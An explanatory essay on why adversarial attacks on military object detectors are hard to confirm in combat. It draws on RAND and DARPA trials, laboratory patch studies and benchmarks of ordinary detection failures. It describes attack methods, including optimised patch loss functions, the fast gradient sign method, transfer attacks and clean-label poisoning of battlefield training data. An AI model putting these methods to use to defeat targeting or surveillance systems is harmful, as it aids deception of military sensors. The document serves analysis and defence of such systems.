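# Why combat use of adversarial machine learning is hard to observe or confirm

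## What an adversarial attack is, and what it takes to confirm one in combat

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to deliberately make machine-learning systems fail, and how to prevent it. A machine-learning system works from patterns extracted from examples rather than from rules that somebody wrote down. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the system's input, or to the examples it learns from, that is meant to make it err. Researchers described such attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to compute changes to an input that would make a neural network misclassify it. The American standards institute NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

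Adversarial attacks matter to armed forces because they now use machine-learning systems to find targets. Ukraine's forces alone strike with more than 70 different systems that rely on AI and computer vision, according to *Smart weapons*, by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine. Yet nobody has publicly shown that an adversarial attack worked in combat. This is hard to prove, partly because of how these systems produce their answers and partly because of how much a proof would have to contain.

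### From pixels to a decision

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour. To build a vision model, developers collect many images in which people have marked and named the objects, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs agree with the labels. The trained model takes a new image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Many detectors also compute an "objectness" score, which rates whether the box contains any object. These scores reflect how closely the pixels resemble the objects labelled as tanks in training. A bush can therefore score high, so none of the scores is a reliable probability that a tank is there.

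A threshold turns the score into a decision. If the developers set it at 0.5, a tank that scores 0.82 appears on the operator's screen and a tank that scores 0.46 does not. A lower threshold detects more tanks but also mislabels more bushes as tanks. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, demonstrated such scores to a reporter for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. A percentage appeared above each Russian vehicle, as high as 90% for some near the camera and lower for those in the background. A drone programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told the same outlet that reliability drops quickly when a target fills only a few pixels.

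What follows a detection depends on the system. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, a neural network on a Ukrainian strike drone picks out equipment or people, a human operator makes the final decision, and the drone can then lock on and keep flying at the target even if jamming cuts its link. In an intelligence system, the detections go to analysts. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, from the American mapping and imagery agency NGA, describes how the agency's part of the Pentagon's Maven project detects and identifies objects in imagery and video for them. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recounts public demonstrations in which a user selects an AI-detected target, compares the weapons available nearby, orders a strike and watches its effects on surveillance feeds. In both kinds of system, an object that scores below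 the threshold does not appear, and the operator does not see that it scored 0.46.

### The main kinds of attack

Evasion is an attack on a model already in use. The attacker leaves the model alone and alters its input, as when a crew changes the look of a truck so that a passing drone's detector will score it too low. The usual laboratory tool is an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern designed to make a vision model miss or misread an object. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, made patches against a detector of cars seen from above. An algorithm changed the patch little by little so as to reduce the quantity

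L(P) = max(S) + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

Here P is the patch and max(S) is the detector's highest objectness score in the image. NPS penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and TV penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. Woo and Lee then printed the patch at about 1.2 by 0.84 metres and put it on a car's roof. Outdoors, the car's objectness score fell to between 20% and 34% of its value without the patch.

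At those ratios, a car's score would fall from 0.90 to between 0.18 and 0.31. A detector would miss the car if its threshold were 0.5 but still report it if the threshold were 0.15. Whether a patch works therefore depends partly on a setting its makers may never see. Simulation was also a poor guide to field performance. Strips laid around the car did best in simulation, cutting objectness by 85.5% on average, but the roof patch held up better once printed.

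Data poisoning corrupts the examples a model learns from. Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform offers companies 5 million labelled battlefield frames, and CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that developers may also draw on open material from social media. An enemy could post staged footage of its own vehicles and hope it ends up in a training set. The enemy would control the images but not the labels Ukrainian staff gave them. NIST calls this clean-label poisoning and treats it as a realistic threat.

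Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. Woo and Lee's was a white-box attack, meaning they had full knowledge of their target, including its parameters. An army would be in that position if it captured a drone and extracted the model from its chip. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no inside knowledge and can at most feed inputs to the model and watch the answers. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, attacked a small image classifier and needed about 7 queries on average with white-box access, against about 63 with a black-box method. A truck driver underneath a drone gets no answers to queries and sees only whether the drone dives or flies on.

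An attacker without feedback can still try transfer, which means designing a pattern to fool their own model and hoping it also fools the enemy's. An army could train a substitute detector on photographs of its own trucks, design paint to fool that detector, and send the painted trucks out. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. The vehicle camouflage in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) cut a standard measure of detection accuracy by at least 47.1% on black-box models, but the physical test consisted of projecting the patterns onto model vehicles fixed to a whiteboard and photographing them with a smartphone. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, cite tests under more realistic conditions, in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33%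 of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything.

An image is out of distribution when it is unlike the examples a model was trained on, which makes the model more likely to misread it. The term describes the input and does not imply an attack. Snow can lower the score of a detector trained on summer footage in this way, and so can paint that an enemy applies to its vehicles. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* quotes Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, as saying that Russia's striped vehicles "no longer look, to the AI classifier, like the images it was trained on".

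### A narrow and a broad meaning

Specialists disagree about how much ingenuity an adversarial attack requires. Raff and colleagues use a narrow definition, in which a specific algorithm must find the adversarial example. In their notation, the attacker A turns an input x into A(x), keeps the change within a limit, ‖A(x) − x‖ ≤ ε, and gets the model f to return something other than the right answer y, so that f(A(x)) ≠ y. In 2016, Twitter users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into posting racist messages. This falls outside the definition because people did it by hand, and Raff and colleagues exclude such human-only cases from their review of real incidents. The remaining attacks, whose patterns somebody computed against a model, can be called optimised attacks.

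*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Alhajjar, 2022), an essay for a NATO air power centre, defines an adversarial attack broadly, as any input that an attacker "has intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake", whatever the method. NIST's real-world examples of evasion are similarly broad. They include people who wore masks or wigs to get past ID.me, a face-recognition service that recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. NIST also describes a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples about which the detector was uncertain, they found 100 adversarial ones, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images without any optimisation. In civilian life, then, attacks that fit the broad definition are common, but optimised ones are hard to find outside research.

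The answer to whether adversarial attacks have been used in combat depends on the same distinction. Nobody has publicly identified an optimised attack on a battlefield, not even a failed one. Cruder attempts based on guesswork have been made, if the tyres on Russian bombers and the stripes on Russian trucks were meant to confuse machine vision, as is usually assumed. Writers who disagree about whether such attacks have happened may therefore be applying different definitions to the same photographs.

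Even in the broad sense, an adversarial attack has to be deliberately aimed at a model. An army that hangs a net over a tank to hide it from pilots has not carried out an adversarial attack, though the net may well defeat a detection model. Hanging the same net to defeat the model would qualify, but the net would look identical from the air.

### The five facts

To confirm that an attack succeeded in combat, someone has to establish five facts about the same event. In the table, "attacker" means the side that tries to fool the model, and "victim" means the side that owns the model, even if that side's drones are doing the bombing. "Outsiders" are journalists, researchers and anyone else who depends on public evidence.

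| Fact | Attacker | Victim | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model was in use | Guesses, unless it has captured or hacked the system | Knows | Rarely knows |
| The enemy altered the model's input or training data to fool it | Knows | May see the alteration, must infer the purpose | May see paint, will not see poisoned data |
| The model erred | Sees only whether a strike came | Knows if it has an independent record of what was there | Almost never knows |
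| The alteration caused the error | Can test a captured copy or a substitute | Can test the real model, if it kept the images | Cannot test |
| The error changed the outcome | Knows its own losses, not the enemy's plans | Knows its own plans, perhaps not what it missed | Sees wreckage, or none |

Outside observers have struggled to establish even whether a model was in use, in a case that had nothing to do with adversarial attacks. A United Nations report listed Turkish-built Kargu-2 drones among the weapons that harassed retreating forces in Libya, and many readers took it as the first record of autonomous weapons attacking people. But the Kargu-2 can fly under manual control or steer itself by machine vision, and a commentary in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the Red Cross's legal casebook, points out that the UN report did not say outright that the drones had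 killed anyone without human supervision. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that "an autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one". Knowing the equipment does not help much either. The TFL-1, a guidance module for small Ukrainian drones, has one mode for manual tracking and two for AI targeting, according to the news agency RBC-Ukraine, so a wreck with a TFL-1 inside may have come from a flight on which no model chose or recognised anything.

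The victim is better placed to spot errors, but mostly those that leave a trace. If a drone dives at a painted outline on a runway, somebody will notice. But when the model misses a target that was in view, nothing appears on the screen, and the victim needs ground truth, an independent record of what was really there, to recognise the miss. A person watching the same video can sometimes supply it. A Ukrainian drone officer told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests pilots regularly saw targets that the AI had failed to detect. Where the model is used so that people don't have to watch, there may be nobody to catch the miss.

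Proving cause is harder still, because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the attack. Woo and Lee could photograph the same car with and without the patch, and in trials such as RAND's the experimenters know what both sides did. In combat, each event happens only once. The victim can try to reconstruct the missing case by digitally removing the pattern from stored images and running them through the model again. The attacker can test the pattern beforehand, but a test on a substitute model shows only that the pattern fools the substitute. Ordinary error is also always a possible explanation. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports that Avengers detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown in its video streams, and the 30% it misses can be explained without an attack.

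The attacker knows that its truck got through, but not whether the drone overhead was looking for trucks, had a warhead left, or had an operator who saw the truck and chose to hit the fuel tanker behind it instead. The victim could answer those questions, but only for a truck it knows it missed. Surveillance feeds record the effects of strikes that somebody ordered, so they are not much use when nobody considered a strike.

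So the attacker normally has the evidence of intent and the victim has the model, and neither can confirm an attack from its own records alone. Espionage could give either side the missing evidence. An attacker inside the victim's network might see the model's scores fall, and a victim who captured the attacker's design files would have written evidence of the attack's purpose. Raff and colleagues argue that white-box attacks on companies would generally follow a security breach, so the attackers most likely to succeed may also be the best placed to see whether they did. They consider governments especially exposed because a government's adversaries are other states with the resources to try many approaches at once.

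### Attempt, effect and consequence

Press reports tend to combine three claims: that someone attempted an attack, that it had an effect, and that it had a consequence. An attempt requires only that someone altered something in order to fool a model. No model has to be in use, since a crew can paint its truck to fool AI drones in a sector where every drone has a human pilot. An effect requires that a model was in use, that it made an error, and that the alteration caused the error. A consequence also requires that the error changed what happened, for example that a truck survived when it would otherwise have burned, or that a missile hit concrete instead of its target.

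Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the next. A sharp photograph of a striped truck is good evidence that the truck was painted and fair evidence that someone was trying to fool a detector, but it doesn't show how any model scored the truck. An expert who says the stripes could confuse a detector is predicting an effect, perhaps correctly, not reporting that a detector failed. Even if the stripes do confuse a detector, the outcome may not change. Humphreys told RFE/RL that a human can easily see through the disguise, and a drone operator who picks targets from live video may pick the truck whether or not the software detects it.

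With data poisoning, by contrast, people may notice the effect before they suspect the cause. A corrupted training set gives observers nothing to photograph, so the first sign might be a model that keeps missing one type of vehicle, and months could pass before anyone suspects that an enemy was involved.

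## Trials in which both sides' actions are known

In a trial, the same people design the attack, run the model and know what was in front of the camera, so they can establish all five facts. A trial shows what a working attack looks like. It can also be used to test how much of the result a drone operator or a journalist would still have recognised without the experimenters' private knowledge.

RAND, an American policy research institute, ran several such trials with the Pentagon's systems in mind. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) studied attacks meant to hide objects from AI. In their scenario, one side (Blue) is searching for a valuable object that belongs to the other (Red). Blue collects more video, radar images and intercepted signals than its people can review, so AI reviews them and people check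 what it reports. They have no routine reason to look at footage in which the AI reports nothing.

### What the attacker needs to know

The RAND team first attacked a small image classifier, a model that gives each picture a single label. Its pictures came from CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny images in ten classes, such as cars, dogs and ships. The classifier labelled 73% of unaltered images correctly. The team then altered 10,000 images with the fast gradient sign method, which works out for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, and shifts them all a little in the harmful direction:

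x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, and ε the size of the shift. An attacker without access to the model has to compute the shift on a substitute model. Zhang and colleagues tested five levels of attacker knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Everything, including the parameters (white-box) | 8% |
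| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten classes would score 10%, so the white-box attack left the classifier slightly less accurate than chance. The attack was surprisingly close to as effective when the attacker did not know the classifier's details. The team suspected that this was partly luck, because the images in CIFAR-10 are so alike that a substitute model may closely resemble the original. The attack also changed every pixel after the picture had been taken, which in practice would require access to Blue's computers.

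The experimenters could calculate the fall from 73% to 18% only because they had the correct label for each image. A user in the field would have seen only plausible answers, such as "ship", "dog" and "truck", and would have had to notice that they did not match the pictures or that the mix of classes had become unusual.

### A Jeep in the Mojave

For a more realistic test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in Kern County, California, while a hired photographer filmed it from a drone, with and without printed patches. The drone recorded 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). The main patches were four feet square. Some patches were placed on the Jeep and others on the ground along its route. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical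 details.

The patches worked almost perfectly when the team pasted them into images digitally. One detector, trained on drone footage of a Humvee, had an average precision of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, which measures how well it found the right objects while avoiding false reports. The larger patch cut this score to 0.02, while a random pattern of the same size left it at 0.71, so the computed pattern caused the drop. For a detector trained on overhead pictures of cars, the optimised patch cut the score from 0.45 to zero, but a random patch cut it to 0.27 just by covering part of the scene.

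The team published two conflicting accounts of what happened outdoors. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the patches distracted the detectors at about 100 feet, where the software detected the Jeep as two separate objects. They wrote that the effect vanished higher up because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Hartnett and colleagues wrote that they could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended".

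The disagreement may come partly from the standard used to judge the patches. Hartnett and colleagues had designed them to attract a cluster of false detections and to suppress real objects nearby, and a Jeep with two boxes around it fits neither aim. But they also concluded that the patches had caused no errors at all, and reporting one Jeep as two objects is an error. So people who owned the model, the patch and the vehicle, and who had footage with and without the attack, still described its effect in two ways. The effect was also harder to judge because one detector often labeled the Jeep a building when no patch was present, and because glare, dust and trees interfered.

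The experimenters could find out why the patches did so badly. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced many false detections, while a photograph of a blank white wall produced none, so the printing had not ruined the pattern. Patches also worked when pasted digitally into the desert footage. The problem therefore lay in filming the printed patches from a distance. In a digital check, shrinking either the patch or the picture to 89.5% of its size removed the effect completely. The printed patch was off by far more than that. At the scale of the satellite images used to make one pattern, the patch would have been 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the paper.

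Zhang and colleagues inferred that an army hiding something from high-flying sensors might need patches as big as football fields, which would be too large for moving vehicles. This inference goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the team used one attack method, modest detectors and little computing power, and trained only one patch to tolerate changes of scale. The trial does show that an attack can succeed at one height and fail at another, with nothing on the operator's screen to show where it stops working.

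### One correct detection every 3.3 seconds

The RAND team also considered a hypothetical patch that fools the detector in 99% of frames. In video running at 30 frames a second, the detector would still correctly detect the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. Zhang and colleagues thought that a clever algorithm could build an accurate track of the vehicle from these detections.

According to an accompanying note, the estimate assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that success in one frame doesn't change the chance of success in the next. Under that assumption, the chance of a vehicle staying hidden for ten seconds, or 300 frames, would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. But two frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture. At the opposite extreme, the attack would either work or fail for ten seconds at a stretch. The detector would still see the vehicle in 1% of frames overall,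 but the vehicle would have a 99% chance of staying hidden through any one stretch, and the detections would come in a ten-second burst about every 17 minutes on average.

Real errors are probably closer to the bursts. The Jeep trial suggests this, since the effect depended on altitude, and a drone's altitude changes gradually. There is more direct evidence in a newer experiment, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, in which Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) photographed die-cast model vehicles with and without a printed decal, in several kinds of light. In six of the seven poses within the range of heights they were studying, the decal hardly changed the detector's confidence. In the seventh, it lowered confidence by 0.15 on average. The effect depended on the view, and repeating the photograph from the same spot added little information.

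The estimate is therefore too reassuring for anyone who needs to find a truck in the next half minute. Clustering can also help the defender, because a drone that reaches an angle at which the pattern fails may then detect the truck continuously. But clustering makes the pattern's effect harder to recognize, because the screen shows an empty road for long stretches. If the errors were independent, a box would flash up every few seconds over the same moving spot, and an analyst might well wonder why.

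### How long an attack could go unnoticed

Zhang and colleagues drew a diagram of how a military would respond to an attack on its AI, based on the strategist John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks. Installing a software update takes hours, and retraining people takes weeks. They give no figure for how long it takes to notice the attack, saying only that the time is highly variable and depends on luck, how often people make spot checks, or statistical alerts.

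A defender might discover a miss by luck, if a patrol walks past a rocket launcher in a field the detector had passed as empty. An analyst could spot-check a sample of the footage in which the software found nothing, but that takes the labour the software was bought to save. A program could raise an alarm when detections in one sector drop well below their usual level, but they would also drop if the enemy had driven its vehicles somewhere else. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks that make a detector miss things put the defender at a disadvantage, because such attacks are "designed to remain unnoticed".

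Defenders can recover quickly once they notice an attack. In a simulation, the team added corner reflectors, metal shapes that send back a strong radar echo, to vehicles in radar images. A detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after the team retrained it on images with reflectors. An attack may therefore work for months before it is discovered but only once afterward. Most of its value to the attacker depends on how long discovery takes, and the diagram has no number for that stage.

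An attack's strength is also a poor guide to how noticeable it is. The RAND team altered recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers to confuse software that identifies voices. The software got 82% right on unaltered recordings. Crudely reducing the sampling rate cut that to 32%, while an optimised attack borrowed from a different task cut it only to 70%. But when the team plotted statistical features of the recordings, the crude alterations were separate from the originals, while the optimised one was much harder to distinguish.

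### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

The clearest demonstration of a fooled military detector involved no pattern computed to deceive it. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, describes it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, drawing on Phil Root of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes the main passages. The target was a robot, not a security camera as the headline says, and came from Squad X, a DARPA programme. It was meant to warn infantry of people approaching. Marines spent six days walking around in front of it so that its software could learn what people look like. On the seventh day they played a game in which any Marine who touched the robot without being detected would win.

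The robot detected none of the eight Marines who approached it. According to Business Insider, which also quotes the book, the robot was in the middle of a traffic circle. Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres to reach it, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and one came disguised as a fir tree. The published excerpts do not explain how the other three reached it.

According to Scharre, the software had learned to recognise people walking, so people who somersaulted or wore a box were out of distribution. This was an adversarial attack only in the broad sense, because the participants guessed at what would fool the software instead of using an algorithm. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do by 2023, and it certainly doesn't show what detectors can do now.

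Observers could tell what had happened because they could see both the Marines and the detector's output. They knew that a model was running, that the Marines meant to fool it, and that it detected none of the eight as they walked, rolled and shuffled towards it. The Marines confirmed the outcome by touching the robot. The cause is less certain, because Task & Purpose gives no figure for how often the robot would have detected a Marine who walked up normally that day. The evidence that the Marines' tactics fooled the detector is therefore limited to the six days of training and the eight failures in eight attempts.

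An observer would have found nothing in the robot's log alone, and a photograph of the traffic circle by itself would have shown just a cardboard box.

### Field tests of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since computed far more elaborate patterns, but many of their physical tests use scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 model cars. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), a covering of patterned film hid a 1:18 model from three families of detector in 66% to 73% of cases, less often than in simulation. The projected patterns in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* succeeded every time, but the set of images was too small to support the usual accuracy score.

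Adversarial patterns have also been tested at full size. For *VFACamou* (2026), a person wore a printed long-sleeved shirt and trousers outdoors while a drone filmed from different angles and distances, and the experimenters reported that the pattern stayed effective. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) tested a pattern that covered a real Audi against the kind of vision system that self-driving cars use. The experimenters counted a success only if the system detected the car in its ordinary paint and then failed to detect it in camouflage. This comparison helps show that the camouflage caused the failure, but in combat there would be no uncamouflaged copy of the vehicle to compare.

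Even with such a comparison, outdoor results can be hard to interpret. Woo and Lee point out that nobody can take perfectly matched pictures from the air, because the light, the camera and the car all shift between flights, so outdoor trials compare averages over many frames. The outdoor scores they published in 2026 come from an older trial, which they credit. In that trial, Du, Chen and colleagues filmed three cars from a tall building and from a drone (*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, 2021). Their patches lowered the detector's scores by 25% to 85%, depending on the car and the conditions. In sunshine, a white car with a patch on its roof kept 29% of its usual score on a side street and 75% in a car park.

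Covering part of a vehicle can make it harder to detect even if the pattern on the covering was not optimised. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random patch on the roof cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 20%, and an optimised one cut it to 6%. Shrestha and colleagues found in simulation that between half and nine-tenths of their decals' apparent success against detectors came from having any object of that size on the vehicle. A soldier who finds a garish sheet on a truck that the software missed therefore cannot conclude that anyone had computed the pattern, because a tarpaulin might have had most of the same effect.

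A successful attack can be hard to notice. In the simulated cases that Shrestha and colleagues illustrate, vehicles that had scored between 0.57 and 0.90 dropped to between 0.42 and 0.49, just below the detector's threshold. With the printed decals, none of the 21 pairs of photographs taken within the intended range of heights showed a success, though a sample this small cannot exclude a success rate as high as 13%. The one clear success came at closer range, where the score fell from 0.57 to 0.36, which would have looked to an operator like any other faint target.

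An attack that makes a machine do something is easier to see. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine built FlyTrap, a patterned umbrella that draws in a drone programmed to follow a person, until the drone crashes or someone can catch it. They tested it outdoors for about a year, according to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method* (2026), from Military.com. Whoever holds the umbrella can tell that the attack is working because the drone comes closer. An army that repeatedly lost drones this way would presumably investigate.

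### Testing the systems that armies use

None of these trials attacked a detector that an army is known to use in combat. DARPA set up a programme to address this. According to the programme's page, DARPA's *SABER*, researchers usually test attacks in simulation or in physical settings far more controlled than a battlefield, nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings, and the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian says there is no well-developed way to check systems already in service.

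DARPA's SABER programme is supposed to create a trial in which both sides' actions are known. Its red team, a group that plays the enemy with permission, will attack autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in a series of exercises over 24 months. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the schedule runs into 2027. The programme concentrates on models that recognise and classify things, excludes language models, and allows attacks on the computer that runs a model as well as on the model's inputs, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Such attacks are closer to what a capable enemy might do than putting an adversarial patch on a Jeep.

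The exercises could show which systems are vulnerable, at what distance, and how the failure appears in the logs, but they cannot show whether anyone uses such attacks in war, because the organisers decide in advance that an attack will happen. A red team could defeat every vehicle it is given even if no enemy has ever tried to, or fail against all of them while an enemy with a stolen model succeeds elsewhere.

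## Why a single missed target proves little

In a war, an analyst gets no advance notice that someone will try to fool a detector, and might learn only that a drone flew over a truck and the drone's detector did not report it. The truck may have carried a pattern designed to prevent detection, but detectors also miss vehicles for ordinary reasons, and in bad conditions they can miss nearly everything.

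### Ordinary causes of a miss

Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, measured how light and weather affect three detectors that look for people in drone images. They simulated each condition at three strengths on two sets of photographs and calculated recall, the share of people in view whom the detector found. They set each detector's threshold on clear images and kept it fixed, because a drone crew cannot retune the software whenever conditions change. The table gives the results for one of the detectors, YOLOv11, at the strongest setting.

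| Condition | Recall, images from lower altitude | Recall, images from high altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 89% | 77% |
| Rain | 86% | 6% |
| Glare from water | 67% | 65% |
| Motion blur | 48% | 0.3% |
| Smoke | 39% | 41% |
| Dust | 6% | 10% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The experimenters scaled rain and blur to the size of the image, so the same setting affected people more in the much larger high-altitude images. That may explain why the two columns differ so much for these conditions, but they did not run the test that would confirm it. Smoke and dust reduced image contrast almost equally, yet dust impaired detection far more, and they did not establish why. An operator therefore cannot use the haziness of a picture to judge how much the detector is missing.

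The low-light setting left about a twentieth of the original light, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to dim dusk. On 300 real photographs taken at dusk or at night, the detector found 2 of 759 people. Darkness was probably not the only reason, since these were city scenes and the detector had trained on staged rescues. The results show that conditions can strongly affect a detector, but people are smaller than trucks, so the same figures can't be used to estimate how many trucks a detector would miss.

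Thermal cameras work in the dark, but weather and time of day change how clearly a vehicle stands out from the ground, and background clutter can hide it. Distance also affects detection. In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on American army thermal footage of vehicles 1 to 2.5 kilometres away. Its average precision was 99.6% at those distances and 37.7% at 3 kilometres. The share of T-72 tanks it found and named correctly fell from nearly 100% to 62%, and the share of BTR-70 armoured personnel carriers fell from 100% to 13%.

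Detection can decline abruptly as each pixel covers more ground. In the real drone flights described in *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025), recall was 95% when each pixel covered the least ground, 62% at the second-largest coverage, and 14% at the largest. A drone that climbs a little may therefore stop finding targets it was finding a moment earlier.

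Camera angle has no consistent effect. In *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), object detectors tested on drone images did better when the camera pointed straight down than when it was tilted at 30 degrees, where objects hide one another more. But *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026) tested twelve vision-language models, which can answer questions about a picture, and all of them did worse as the camera moved from 30 degrees to vertical. Attributing a miss to camera angle therefore requires knowing how that particular model responds to it.

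The effect of partial cover on a classifier depends on the cover's texture as well as its extent. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier that correctly named 81% of clear pictures of 18 types of military vehicle. When vertical bars hid about 80% of the picture, accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points. When thin streaks resembling rain hid the same share, it fell by 60.2 points. The streaks break up detail everywhere, including in strips of the vehicle that the bars would leave intact.

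Traditional camouflage can be as damaging to a detector as some laboratory attacks. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on uncamouflaged military vehicles and then tested it on real photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or special camouflage covers. Its average precision fell from 86.6% to 56.8%, though none of the camouflage had been optimised against it. The photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground, and the vehicles remained easy to see. The detector's main difficulty was telling vehicle types apart, so many of its errors would have been wrong labels rather than missed vehicles.

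Detectors also do badly on vehicles and settings missing from their training data. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested detectors trained on civilian images against unpublished military footage from France and Norway. None exceeded 10% average precision on small objects seen from the air. Some of the errors were technicalities, such as a box around a tank that left out the barrel. An army would also normally train its detector on military images, so 10% is a poor guide to systems in service. It is more relevant to a new vehicle that appears at the front before anyone has collected pictures of it.

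Finally, the fault may lie in the equipment. Dirt on a lens or an update to the sensor's software can gradually degrade a model's performance. In the *REOBench* (2025) tests on overhead images, one model's average precision fell from 62.3% to 55.8% with compression damage, to 56.9% with motion blur and to 58.4% when parts of the image were missing. Jamming can do similar damage if the model uses video sent by radio, because a weak signal leaves noise or gaps in the picture.

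These causes combine differently from one flight to the next. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) ran one general-purpose classifier on 289 pictures of vehicles taken from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second, which was of low quality, and 88% on the third.

### Why the output looks the same

A detector's output doesn't indicate why a score is low. With a threshold of 0.5, if a truck with an adversarial pattern and a dusty truck both score 0.3, neither appears on the screen. A wrong label doesn't indicate its cause either. In RAND's desert trial, a detector often labeled the Jeep a building when no patch was present.

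The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, uses "AI corruption" to mean deliberate or unintentional interference that leads to "missing, inaccurate, or misleading results", among other harms. The term therefore covers both enemy paint and heavy fog. The National Academies also warn that models cannot reliably detect when an input is out of distribution. Even a model that could might raise the same alarm for a muddy truck as for a painted one.

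An analyst can sometimes use the rest of the image to judge why a target was missed. If dust obscures the whole scene, dust is the obvious explanation. That doesn't rule out an attack, because a crew that wants to avoid drones has good reason both to paint an adversarial pattern on its truck and to drive when visibility is poor.

### What one miss says about the cause

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much a single miss should raise the suspicion of an attack. The answer depends on how common patterned vehicles are, how often the detector misses them, and how often it misses plain ones. Outsiders don't have any of these numbers, so the figures below are invented.

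Suppose that 1% of vehicles carry a working pattern, and that the detector misses 80% of patterned vehicles and 20% of plain ones. Out of 10,000 vehicles, 100 are patterned, and the detector misses 80 of them. The other 9,900 are plain, and it misses 1,980 of those. The probability that a missed vehicle was patterned is therefore

P(pattern | miss) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.20) = 80 / 2,060 ≈ 4%

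The pattern in this example makes a miss four times as likely, but about 96% of the missed vehicles are plain because plain vehicles are much more common.

If 20% of vehicles are patterned and everything else stays the same, the detector misses 1,600 of the 2,000 patterned vehicles and 1,600 of the 8,000 plain ones, so the probability that a missed vehicle is patterned rises to 50%. The analyst sees the same unreported truck in both cases and cannot tell from it whether patterns are rare or common.

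Even if the missed truck did carry a pattern, something else may have caused the miss. If the 100 patterned vehicles in the first case are otherwise like the rest, the detector would have missed about 20 of them without any pattern. Assuming the pattern never makes a vehicle easier to detect, it caused 60 of the 80 misses. The probability that a pattern caused any given miss is then 60 in 2,060, or about 3%. If 20% of vehicles are patterned, the probability rises to 1,200 in 3,200, or 37.5%.

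If a photograph showed the pattern on the missed truck, the analyst would no longer need to know how common patterns are, and the probability that the pattern caused the miss would be 60 in 80, or 75%. But this assumes that the pattern raises the miss rate from 20% to 80%, and in real cases, whether the pattern works at all is usually in dispute.
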